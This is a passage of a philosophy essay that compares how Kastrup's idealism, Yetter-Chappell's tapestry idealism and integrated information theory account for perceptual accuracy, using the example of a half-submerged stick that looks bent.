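Ann's view of the half-submerged stick is similar. What reaches her boundary depends both on the thoughts that appear as the stick and on those that appear as water. Her visual "dial" responds properly to both and gives the reading that a kinked stick normally produces in air. If the dial is meant to show the stick's shape, its reading is wrong and Ben's is right. If Ann knows about refraction, she can correct for the error, like a pilot who knows that the pressure has dropped, but her dial still gives the wrong reading.

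Kastrup does not explain why the dial counts as indicating the stick's shape and not, say, the direction of the incoming light. He could borrow Chalmers's ordinary standard, which depends on what normally causes an experience. Some difference among the surrounding thoughts would then have to correspond to the difference between straight and bent sticks, although no thought would itself be straight or bent. With this addition, accuracy is neither empty nor automatic on his view, because the target is an experience outside Ann and her reading can fail to correspond to it.

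Chalmers points out that if the universal mind's experiences present a world independent of any mind, it is hallucinating, since there is no such world. Kastrup's universal mind avoids this problem because it has thoughts but no perceptions, and someone who imagines a forest is not hallucinating one.

But the nature of these thoughts is then hard to specify. Chalmers finds a mind whose thoughts have only the structure that physicists describe oddly austere, with little that resembles reasoning or valuing. If the mind has other thoughts as well, they seem to contribute nothing to the physical world. Kastrup models the links among thoughts on human associations, as when a feeling evokes an idea, and also says that the mathematics of physics carries over to the universal mind without loss. He doesn't show how a chain of associations would come to obey the law of refraction.

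### How one mind could be many

Micro-idealists have to explain how many small minds could make up Ann's. Kastrup has to explain how one universal mind could do so, which Chalmers calls the *constitution problem*. Chalmers sets out an argument that this problem has no solution. We can conceive of the universal mind and all its experiences without conceiving of any further subject, such as Ann. If what we can conceive in this way is possible, the universal mind could have been just as it is without Ann existing. But a full ground guarantees whatever it grounds, so the universal mind does not ground Ann.

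One can deny that everything conceivable is possible, as physicalists do about zombies. But that reply is awkward for Kastrup, because he argues against physicalism by claiming that no fact about particles implies a fact about experience. If he requires physicalists to show that the brain's particles guarantee a mind, they can require him to show that a universal mind guarantees Ann's mind.

Kastrup answers that we know dissociation happens. In 2015, doctors reported on a German woman, some of whose alters claimed to be blind. While a blind alter was in control, EEG recordings showed none of the brain activity that normally accompanies sight, although her eyes were open. The activity returned when a sighted alter took over. Scientific American's *Could Multiple Personality Disorder Explain Life, the Universe and Everything?* presents this as demonstrating the "literally blinding power" of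 dissociation. But if the activity was missing, we have little reason to think anyone in that brain was seeing at the time. The case suggests that dissociation can stop a person from seeing, but Kastrup needs a case in which one part of a mind has an experience that another part lacks.

Morton Prince's patient "Miss Beauchamp" comes closer, because one of her alters seemed to stay conscious and active while another was in charge. A 2014 study found that brain scans of DID patients differed from scans of actors imitating them. This supports the view that the disorder is real, but it doesn't show whether a patient contains several subjects or one subject with a fragmented mind.

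The comparison also has to work for a mind without a brain. Richard Carrier, a hostile critic, points out that physicalists can explain dissociation as switching among brain pathways, and asks how it could work if the mind produces neurons rather than the reverse. Kastrup can say that the switching is what dissociation looks like from outside. That reply is consistent, but before life existed, nothing in the universe looked like a DID patient's brain. Chalmers also sees many differences between the universe and such a patient, and finds it unclear what would count as fragmentation in the universe.

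Chalmers thinks the most promising version of the idea is that Ann *is* the universal mind, under one of its many guises. The argument from conceivability then fails, because there is no further subject to leave out. But Ben is the universal mind too, so Ann is Ben. She is also having all of Ben's experiences, and those that make up the stars, without knowing it. Chalmers calls this "a massive failure of introspection". He notes that something similar may happen on a small scale, when people experience more than they can access, but on this view they would be unaware of almost everything they experience.

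Kastrup calls different alters different subjects, but he also says that their separation is an illusion and that each one's basic sense of being an "I" is the universal mind's. If he accepts the identity, he can say that Ann's introspection is incomplete but not otherwise mistaken, since the experiences she finds are really there. But she also believes that she isn't feeling a straight stick, and that belief would be false. This is uncomfortable for anyone who became an idealist because experience seemed better known than anything else.

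It doesn't make perception trivially accurate, though. Ann's experience of a bent stick and the thoughts behind it would be different experiences, even if they belonged to the same mind. A person can likewise be wrong about what they dreamed last night, although both the dream and the memory are theirs.

### The tapestry

Yetter-Chappell, in *Idealism Without God*, starts from Berkeley's God and removes whatever isn't needed to keep a tree in existence while nobody is looking. She drops God's goodness, beliefs, desires and intentions, but keeps the sensory experiences of the tree from every possible point of view and the relations that join them. She calls the result a tapestry, and it changes according to laws of nature.

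We already know the joining relations from our own experience. If we hear a doorbell while reading, we have one experience that includes both the sound and the reading. When we look at a daffodil, its yellow seems to belong with its trumpet shape, and its head seems to be above its stem. Yetter-Chappell thinks the same relations hold the physical world together.

Yetter-Chappell develops the theory at length in her 2025 book, *The view from everywhere*. She considers whether the experiences that make up reality belong to a cosmic mind or to nobody, and prefers to say that they have an experiencer who is nothing over and above the experiences themselves. A theist could object that an experiencer who takes in every point of view at once is a substantial being. A theist could also object that without a God to arrange the experiences, nothing explains why they form a world and not a jumble. Laws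 about how things change don't explain how they are arranged to begin with. But physicalists usually accept some initial arrangement of matter without explanation, and Yetter-Chappell can accept an initial arrangement of experiences in the same way.

The number of threads is a more serious problem for her. When lightning strikes a tree, the way it looks from the north and from the south changes, along with whatever a bat or a Martian would perceive. Yetter-Chappell admits that it would be a miracle if these all changed together for no reason. She suggests that the threads are so closely joined that moving one moves the rest, just as imagining a line across a blue circle divides both the blue and the circle. But the blue fills the circle, whereas nothing in the tree's look from the north determines how a bat would perceive it. As a less elegant alternative, she allows for higher-order laws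 that coordinate the laws for each thread. The theory would then be much more complicated than physics alone.

### Perception as overlap

Yetter-Chappell thinks human minds are not made out of the tapestry but connected with it by further laws, much as a dualist's laws connect minds with brains. This avoids the constitution problem, because she doesn't claim that the tapestry guarantees Ann's existence. But it brings back the dualist's problem of explaining how minds affect bodies. Either Ben's decision to reach for the stick interferes with the laws governing the tapestry, or the decision makes no difference to what his hand does.

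Yetter-Chappell compares two forms that the connecting laws could take. If the laws are *local*, a person's brain state alone determines their experience. Given a certain brain state, the laws generate an experience of a daffodil, whether or not there is one in front of the person. If the laws are *externalist*, the person's surroundings matter too. When no daffodil has affected the brain in the right way, the laws generate a new experience that belongs only to the person's mind, which is a hallucination. When light from a real daffodil has reached the eyes and brain, the laws join an already existing piece of the daffodil to the person's mind instead of generating anything. This requires the chain of causes, but she compares its last step to the opening of a door.

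This is close to naive realism, except that Yetter-Chappell denies that the flower is mind-independent. She thinks a material flower could not be part of a mind, just as it could not be part of a computer simulation, but an experience of yellow easily could be part of a mind. Naive realists can reply that seeing is a relation, and that a flower can stand in a relation to a mind without being mental. She answers that they still have to explain how this relation reveals the flower to anyone.

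On her view, when Ann sees the daffodil's yellow, her experience and the yellow are the same thing. Ann cannot get the yellow wrong once she is in contact with it, but that contact isn't automatic, because an experience can fail to be part of a daffodil. Two experiences of yellow may be exactly alike although only one of them is joined to the tapestry, and the person having them could not tell which. This possibility of failing to make contact is the reply to the charge that accuracy must be trivial because nothing can fail to match itself.

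Contact is also different from accuracy. Someone could hallucinate a daffodil where, by chance, there is a real one that looks exactly like it. The experience would be accurate, but the person would not be perceiving the flower. Similarly, if the laws were local, everyone would have copies of the tapestry's experiences that could be just as accurate as the originals, and nobody would notice the difference. Yetter-Chappell prefers overlap because, before doing any philosophy, people take perception to be more like an open window than a mirror. She thinks we should accept this view unless something forces us to give it up. That is a reasonable starting point, but it gives overlap only a modest advantage over copying.

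### Whether an experience can belong to two minds

Overlap requires a single experience to be part of both Ann's mind and the tapestry. This would be a serious problem if being together in one consciousness were transitive, meaning that whenever A is together with B, and B with C, A is together with C. Ann's toothache is together with the yellow she sees, and the yellow is together with everything else in the tapestry, so her toothache would be part of the physical world. As soon as Ben looked at anything, her toothache would also be together with all of his experiences, and there would be only one mind.

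Yetter-Chappell therefore denies that the relation is transitive. Luke Roelofs agrees with her, while Barry Dainton and Tim Bayne have argued that it is transitive. A crossword shows that the structure she needs is consistent, since two crossing words share one letter but not their other letters.

However, a letter stays the same whatever is next to it, and an experience may not. A grey patch looks lighter on a black background than on a white one. If what an experience is like depended on everything that accompanied it, the yellow in Ann's mind, which occurs alongside a toothache, could not be the yellow in the tapestry, which does not. Yetter-Chappell can include grey-on-black and grey-on-white in the tapestry as separate experiences. But she can't include a separate yellow for every mood and ache a person might have without making the daffodil depend on those moods and aches. She has to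 hold that a colour can stay the same when at least some of the experiences accompanying it differ.

Sam Coleman's argument against panpsychism does not rule out minds that overlap by sharing an experience. He considers one subject who sees only red and another who sees only blue. Neither point of view could survive inside a larger subject who saw both, because seeing *only* red excludes seeing blue. Kastrup uses this argument against theories on which small minds combine. But Ann and the tapestry share an experience without sharing a point of view, so both can include red even if they can't both include only red.

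Kastrup also has to say who owns Ann's experiences. If the universal mind includes its alters, her experiences belong both to her and to it. If it doesn't include them, it is only the largest of many minds and not the whole of reality. He can avoid this choice by saying that Ann and the universal mind are the same subject, but then he has to accept that introspection fails.

### The yellow and purple daffodil

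Yetter-Chappell imagines a twin with inverted colour vision, who sees the daffodil as purple. A bee sees ultraviolet stripes on it. Yetter-Chappell finds no reason to favour any one of these experiences, so she makes them all part of the flower. To avoid making it both yellow all over and purple all over, she ties each colour to a perspective. The flower is yellow from one and purple from another, which is no more contradictory than an ice-cream cone that looks triangular from the side and round from above.

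When Ann looks at the daffodil, it just seems yellow, not yellow from a perspective. So the world may not be exactly as it appears, even on this theory. Yetter-Chappell could say that perception doesn't settle whether the yellow is from a perspective. She says something similar about whether the colours we see are experiences, namely that vision presents blue without presenting it as mental or non-mental.

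It is harder to tell how much perceptual error Yetter-Chappell's view allows. Chalmers argued that if an apple had every perfect colour, no experience of its colour could be wrong, and he concluded that it has none. Yetter-Chappell holds that it has many, so she needs to say which ones it lacks. Suppose a brief fault in Ann's brain makes the daffodil look purple to her. If her perspective is that of anyone with ordinary human vision in her position, the flower is yellow from that perspective and her experience is inaccurate. But the twin also sees purple because of how her visual system works. If the twin's wiring gives her a perspective of her own, perhaps Ann's faulty brain gives Ann one too. If a perspective could include every passing peculiarity of the perceiver, whatever a real daffodil made anyone experience would be accurate, and only hallucinations would count as errors.

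Yetter-Chappell does not go that far, since she denies that vertigo is any part of a daffodil. On her theory, whether an experience is part of the flower doesn't depend on what the person having it thinks. The connecting laws could join Ann to the flower's yellow on most days and generate a private purple when her brain misfires, so perception can still be mistaken. But the theory lacks a principle that explains why the twin's purple is in the tapestry and Ann's is not. Yetter-Chappell relies on our ordinary sense of which experiences are accurate, which gives no clear answer for an inverted twin.

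### The stick in the tapestry

In these papers, Yetter-Chappell explains hallucination but not illusion, though her theory is compatible with at least two accounts of it. On one, the bent look is part of the stick, because that is how the stick looks from the bank. Ann and Ben are then both in contact with the stick and both right, since it is bent from her perspective and straight from his. Ann is mistaken only if she expects it to feel bent, which was Berkeley's answer about the oar. If a fault in her brain made the stick look straight from the bank, *that* experience would be inaccurate. A camera on the bank would also record a bend, which makes this less odd than it sounds.

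On the other account, the laws join Ann to the stick's brown colour but generate the bend only in her mind, like a small hallucination attached to a real thing. Her experience is then inaccurate even if she knows about refraction. But Yetter-Chappell refuses to favour one perspective over another, and it is hard to see why the way the stick looks through air should be part of the stick when the way it looks through water is not.

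Yetter-Chappell has a better way to reach the ordinary verdict. The tapestry contains the stick's molecules as well as its appearances, and she holds that what happens among the molecules produces, by law, what happens on the larger scale. If the molecules lie in a straight row, the stick is straight in a sense that doesn't depend on where anyone stands. Ann's experience is accurate about how the stick looks from the bank but inaccurate about this shape, while Ben's is accurate about the shape. They perceive the same stick, and its shape explains why it looks bent from one place, feels straight in the hand and will slide through a pipe.

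Shape then has a special status that colour lacks, since no arrangement of molecules makes the daffodil yellow rather than purple. This is defensible, because a stick's shape affects what it does to other things, whereas a daffodil would behave the same way if yellow and purple were swapped. But a physicalist would give the same account of the stick's shape. Overlap puts Ann in touch with the stick's colour, but the arrangement of the stick's parts makes her wrong about the bend.

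## Integrated information theory: experience first, the stimulus as trigger

Neither Kastrup nor Yetter-Chappell offers a way to calculate what anyone experiences. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has tried to provide one since 2004, when he proposed integrated information theory (IIT). He and his colleagues start from experience, work out what a physical system must be like to have it, and conclude that, strictly speaking, only conscious things exist. In their mathematical account of perception, the outside world triggers an experience but does not give it its meaning, which leaves it unclear how the experience could be wrong about that world.

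### From experience to its substrate

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, begin with the claim that experience exists, which they think nobody can coherently doubt because doubting is itself an experience. They list five features that they think every conceivable experience has. Suppose someone wakes up and sees a white wall, their bed and their body. The experience exists for that person (intrinsicality). It is this experience and not some other (information). It does not divide into one experience of the left side of the room and another of the right (integration). It has definite contents, which do not include the wall behind the person's head (exclusion). And it has parts that are related to each other, such as the body and the bed it lies on (composition).

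Albantakis and colleagues considered adding that experiences refer to something beyond the subject. They left this out because they think an experience without such reference is conceivable. On their view, an experience does not have to be about anything, so it does not have to be accurate or inaccurate.

Albantakis and colleagues next infer what a physical system needs to have such experiences. They assume that a world exists independently of one's own experience, because this explains the regularities in experience much better than solipsism. They take physical existence to be the power to affect things and be affected by them. A conscious system must therefore affect itself, and must do so as a whole. To measure this, they calculate how much the system's present state specifies about its previous and next states, and how much of that is lost if they divide the system where the division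 matters least. The amount lost is the system's *integrated information*, written φ. When several overlapping systems have integrated information, only the one with the most is conscious.

Parts of the conscious system also have causes and effects within it. Each irreducible combination of a part with its cause and effect is a "distinction", and overlaps among these causes and effects are "relations". Together they form the system's *cause-effect structure*, which is supposed to fully account for what the experience is like. The sum of the φ values of all distinctions and relations is Φ, the quantity of consciousness.

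### What exists for itself

Tononi and his colleagues say that a conscious system exists for itself, whereas anything else exists only for some observer. *The Fundamental Tension in Integrated Information Theory 4.0's Realist Idealism* (Cea, Negro and Signorelli, 2023) quotes their conclusion that bodies, tables, rocks and stars probably "do not truly exist". Albantakis and colleagues also count realism and physicalism among their assumptions, though this conclusion sounds like idealism.

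Cea and colleagues argue that IIT is a form of realist idealism. On their reading, a cause-effect structure is an experience described from outside, and the things that exist independently of one person's experience are other experiences. Some defenders of IIT reject this and say that the identity between experiences and structures explains only what experiences are like, not what is basic. Cea and colleagues reply that this view unnecessarily treats an experience and its structure as two things.

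*Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) describes the view as a distinctive kind of panpsychism. Conscious systems never overlap, but every piece of matter belongs to one, so they cover space like tiles. Nearly all of them have only minimal experiences, which Tononi and his colleagues call "ontological dust". This is compatible with the idealist reading, and it means that a stick could consist of this dust.

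The dust also helps with a problem that Cea, Negro and Signorelli, in *Only consciousness truly exists?*, illustrate with three connected units, A, B and C. At first, the pair AB has a φ of 0.32 and AC has 0.28, so AB is conscious and C supposedly does not exist in its own right. If someone switches C on and connects it to itself, AC has 0.30 and AB only 0.29. AB stops being conscious, and so stops truly existing, although nothing inside it has changed. It is hard to see how altering something that does not exist could do this. A defender can reply that C does exist, as a heap of dust. Perception needs the same reply, because if a stick existed only in its observers' experiences, Ann would again have only appearances to be right or wrong about.

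### The evidence from brains

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested IIT against global neuronal workspace theory, according to which people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely. Supporters of both theories worked with neutral researchers to settle the design and the predictions in advance. The team showed 256 people images for varying lengths of time and recorded their brain activity. Some activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the image did, as IIT predicts, but the areas there did not stay synchronised, which counts against the theory. The results also count against the workspace theory, because the burst of activity it predicts when an image disappears was mostly missing. The test does not show whether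 experience is basic, because the predictions concern where and when the brain is active during an experience, and an idealist and a physicalist could accept the same results.

Barrett and colleagues make a similar point about the most encouraging evidence for IIT. When researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse, the response is more varied and spreads further in people who are awake than in people who are deeply asleep or under anaesthetic. This supports the theory's "weak" version, that consciousness goes with integrated and varied brain activity, but does not require the "strong" version, which identifies experiences with cause-effect structures everywhere in nature.

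The strong version is also hard to test for a mathematical reason. Calculating Φ requires the probability of each next state given only the present one. In a brain described at the usual scales, the next state also depends on earlier ones, so Φ has no definite value. Barrett and colleagues add that nobody has calculated Φ for any real physical system.

### The stimulus as a trigger

Mayner, Juel and Tononi (2024), in *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching*, apply the theory to perception. They hold that what an experience means to its subject is the same as what it feels like, and that the system's cause-effect structure determines both. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024), in *Shannon information and integrated information*, give the example of a house on fire, which has a similar meaning whether someone sees it, imagines it or dreams of it. A stimulus can put the brain into a certain state,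 but the brain's own connections give that state its meaning.

Mayner and colleagues illustrate this with a small simulated system, B1, which has 13 units that can each be on or off. Eight of the units copy the input from eight sensors. Each of four "detectors" receives input from five neighbouring copies, and a single top unit tends to switch on when any detector does. The detectors respond to "segments", meaning two or three adjacent active units with inactive ones on either side (01100, 00110 or 01110). A second system, B2, has the same layout, but its detectors respond to an odd number of active units in the centre (00100 or 01110).

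B1 can "dream" when disconnected from its sensors. Even with all 13 units off, it has a structure of at least 115 distinctions and 54,432 relations, with a Φ of 404.44. These figures come from a sample because calculating the whole structure would take too long. Mayner and colleagues also assume, without checking, that the system is the kind of whole that could be conscious, so the figures illustrate the theory and are not evidence that B1 feels anything.

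When the sensors are connected, the *triggering coefficient* measures how far a stimulus is responsible for the state of some part of the system:

*t* = log₂(*p*/*q*) / log₂(1/*q*)

Here *p* is the probability of that state given the stimulus, and *q* is its average probability over all possible stimuli. The coefficient is 1 if the stimulus guarantees the state, and 0 if it makes the state no more likely. For example, when the sensors show 01110011, B1's top unit switches on and has a coefficient of 0.83. The probability that the unit is on is about 0.87 with that stimulus, compared with 0.44 on average.

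A distinction's *perception value* is its φ multiplied by its triggering coefficient. Relations get a value in the same way, but with the average coefficient of the distinctions they connect. The sum of all these values is the *perceptual richness* of the experience. Contents triggered by a stimulus have coefficients near 1, while dreamed or hallucinated contents have coefficients near 0. Under the theory, seeing a fire therefore differs from dreaming of one in what caused the experience, even if the two feel exactly alike.

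A stimulus containing 01110 switches on the same units in B1 and B2. Mayner and colleagues nevertheless think that B1 would experience a segment and B2 an odd-numbered pattern, because the two systems' detectors would have responded differently to other stimuli. They conclude that every perception is an interpretation.

### Perceptual differentiation and matching

Some environments engage a system more than others. To measure this, Mayner and colleagues present a sequence of stimuli, *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, and calculate *perceptual differentiation*:

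*D* = Σ maxᵢ *p*(*xᵢ*, *c*)

They take the highest perception value, *p*(*xᵢ*, *c*), for each distinction or relation *c* that appears in the sequence, and add these values up, so a repeated experience adds nothing to the total. (Here *p* is not a probability.) A film should score high because it triggers many different meanings, while television static should score low even though its frames differ more from one another pixel by pixel.

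*Matching* is the difference between what an environment triggers and what random stimuli trigger, averaged over many trials:

*M* = max E[*D*(environment) − *D*(noise)]

The maximum is over unbroken stretches of the sequence. This matters because random stimuli would eventually include every possible pattern and so trigger everything the system can perceive.

In the "segment" environment, one process activates three adjacent sensors with a probability of 0.6, and another activates two with a probability of 0.9. Each sensor also has a 5% chance of switching on at random. In the "odd" environment, the process that activates two sensors activates just one instead. Over 32 trials of four stimuli each, B1 matched the segment environment better than the odd one (*p* = 0.002), and B2 did the reverse (*p* = 0.044). This is expected, since Mayner and colleagues designed the systems that way. In animals,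 they expect evolution and learning to produce the match. On their account, being awake strengthens the connections that regular features of the world activate, and sleep weakens those that reflect only coincidences.

### Whether matching is accuracy

Matching describes how a system responds to a whole environment, so it does not apply to a single perception. An example from Mayner and colleagues shows that judging a perception by how much it contributes to matching would not work either. They replace the process that activates three sensors with a second process that activates two. Sometimes the pairs activated by the two processes overlap by one sensor, so that three adjacent sensors are active. B1 then has the same experience as it would from a genuine three-unit segment. Mayner and colleagues call this a "trick of the light", since nothing in the environment produces three-unit segments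 as such.

The false segment has the same perception value as a genuine one because the formulas include the stimulus and the system's response but not what produced the stimulus. It can even raise perceptual differentiation by adding distinctions that two-unit segments do not trigger. So a system could match its environment well partly because it is often fooled. Similarly, the information between Hoffman's conscious agents could not be used to tell which colour would be correct.

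However, accuracy does not become trivial if meaning comes from within, since a newspaper story can have a fixed meaning and still be false. Negro (2024), in *Consciousness and Content*, defines "phenomenal intentionality theory" as the view that consciousness grounds mental content. On this theory, an experience gets its content from what it is like to have it. A defender of IIT could accept this and say that the world determines whether the content is correct.

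Mayner and colleagues come close to this when they say that B1's experience of a three-unit segment has a "referent" if a process that generates such segments triggered it. This standard can apply to single perceptions. Even in the original segment environment, a sensor may switch on at random beside a two-unit segment and produce a false three-unit one. The resulting experience would lack a referent, although B1 matches the environment well.

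But the standard assumes that the experience is about the process that activated the sensors. Three adjacent sensors really were active, so B1 would be right if its experience were only about them. Kastrup's account of Ann's visual dial also left open what the experience is about, and how an experience feels does not seem to settle that question.

The system's history might determine whether an experience is accurate. Mayner and colleagues compare the relation between an experience and its environment to an adaptation, "an interpretation that works well enough". One could build on this by saying that an experience is accurate if it occurs in the presence of the kind of thing that shaped the connections behind it. This is close to Chalmers's ordinary standard, but it has an odd consequence. An exact copy of Ann's brain, assembled by chance a moment ago, would share her experiences, but none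 of them would yet be accurate or inaccurate. Defenders of IIT can accept this because they claim only that meaning is intrinsic, not that accuracy is.

### The half-submerged stick

Light from the stick puts Ann's brain into a state that a bent stick in air would normally produce. The triggering coefficients are presumably high for both Ann and Ben, because each one's experience depends reliably on a stimulus. Rivers full of half-submerged sticks might also engage Ann's visual system as richly as they engage Ben's sense of touch. So neither triggering nor matching favours Ben.

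The appeal to history does count Ann's experience as inaccurate, because bent things she has seen and handled shaped the connections that now make the stick look bent, and nothing bent is there. This holds even if she knows about refraction, since her knowledge does not change what the experience means. Mayner and colleagues point out that a system able to act on its surroundings could tell two overlapping segments from a real three-unit one, and might then lose its misleading detector. Ann can likewise wade in and feel the stick, but it will still look bent from the bank, perhaps because the same connections help her see correctly when something really is bent.

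It is harder to say what makes the stick straight. If it consists of ontological dust, its shape must depend on how its many tiny experiences are related, and micro-idealists had trouble explaining what the distance between two such experiences could be. Defenders of IIT can appeal to causal relations, since they define physical existence by cause and effect. They do not think these relations have to resemble space as people experience it. Mayner and colleagues say B1 would perceive even pure noise as spread out in space, because of how its own units are connected. Ben's experience could then be accurate because the dust has the right causal pattern, even if nothing outside him is extended in the way the stick feels to his hand.
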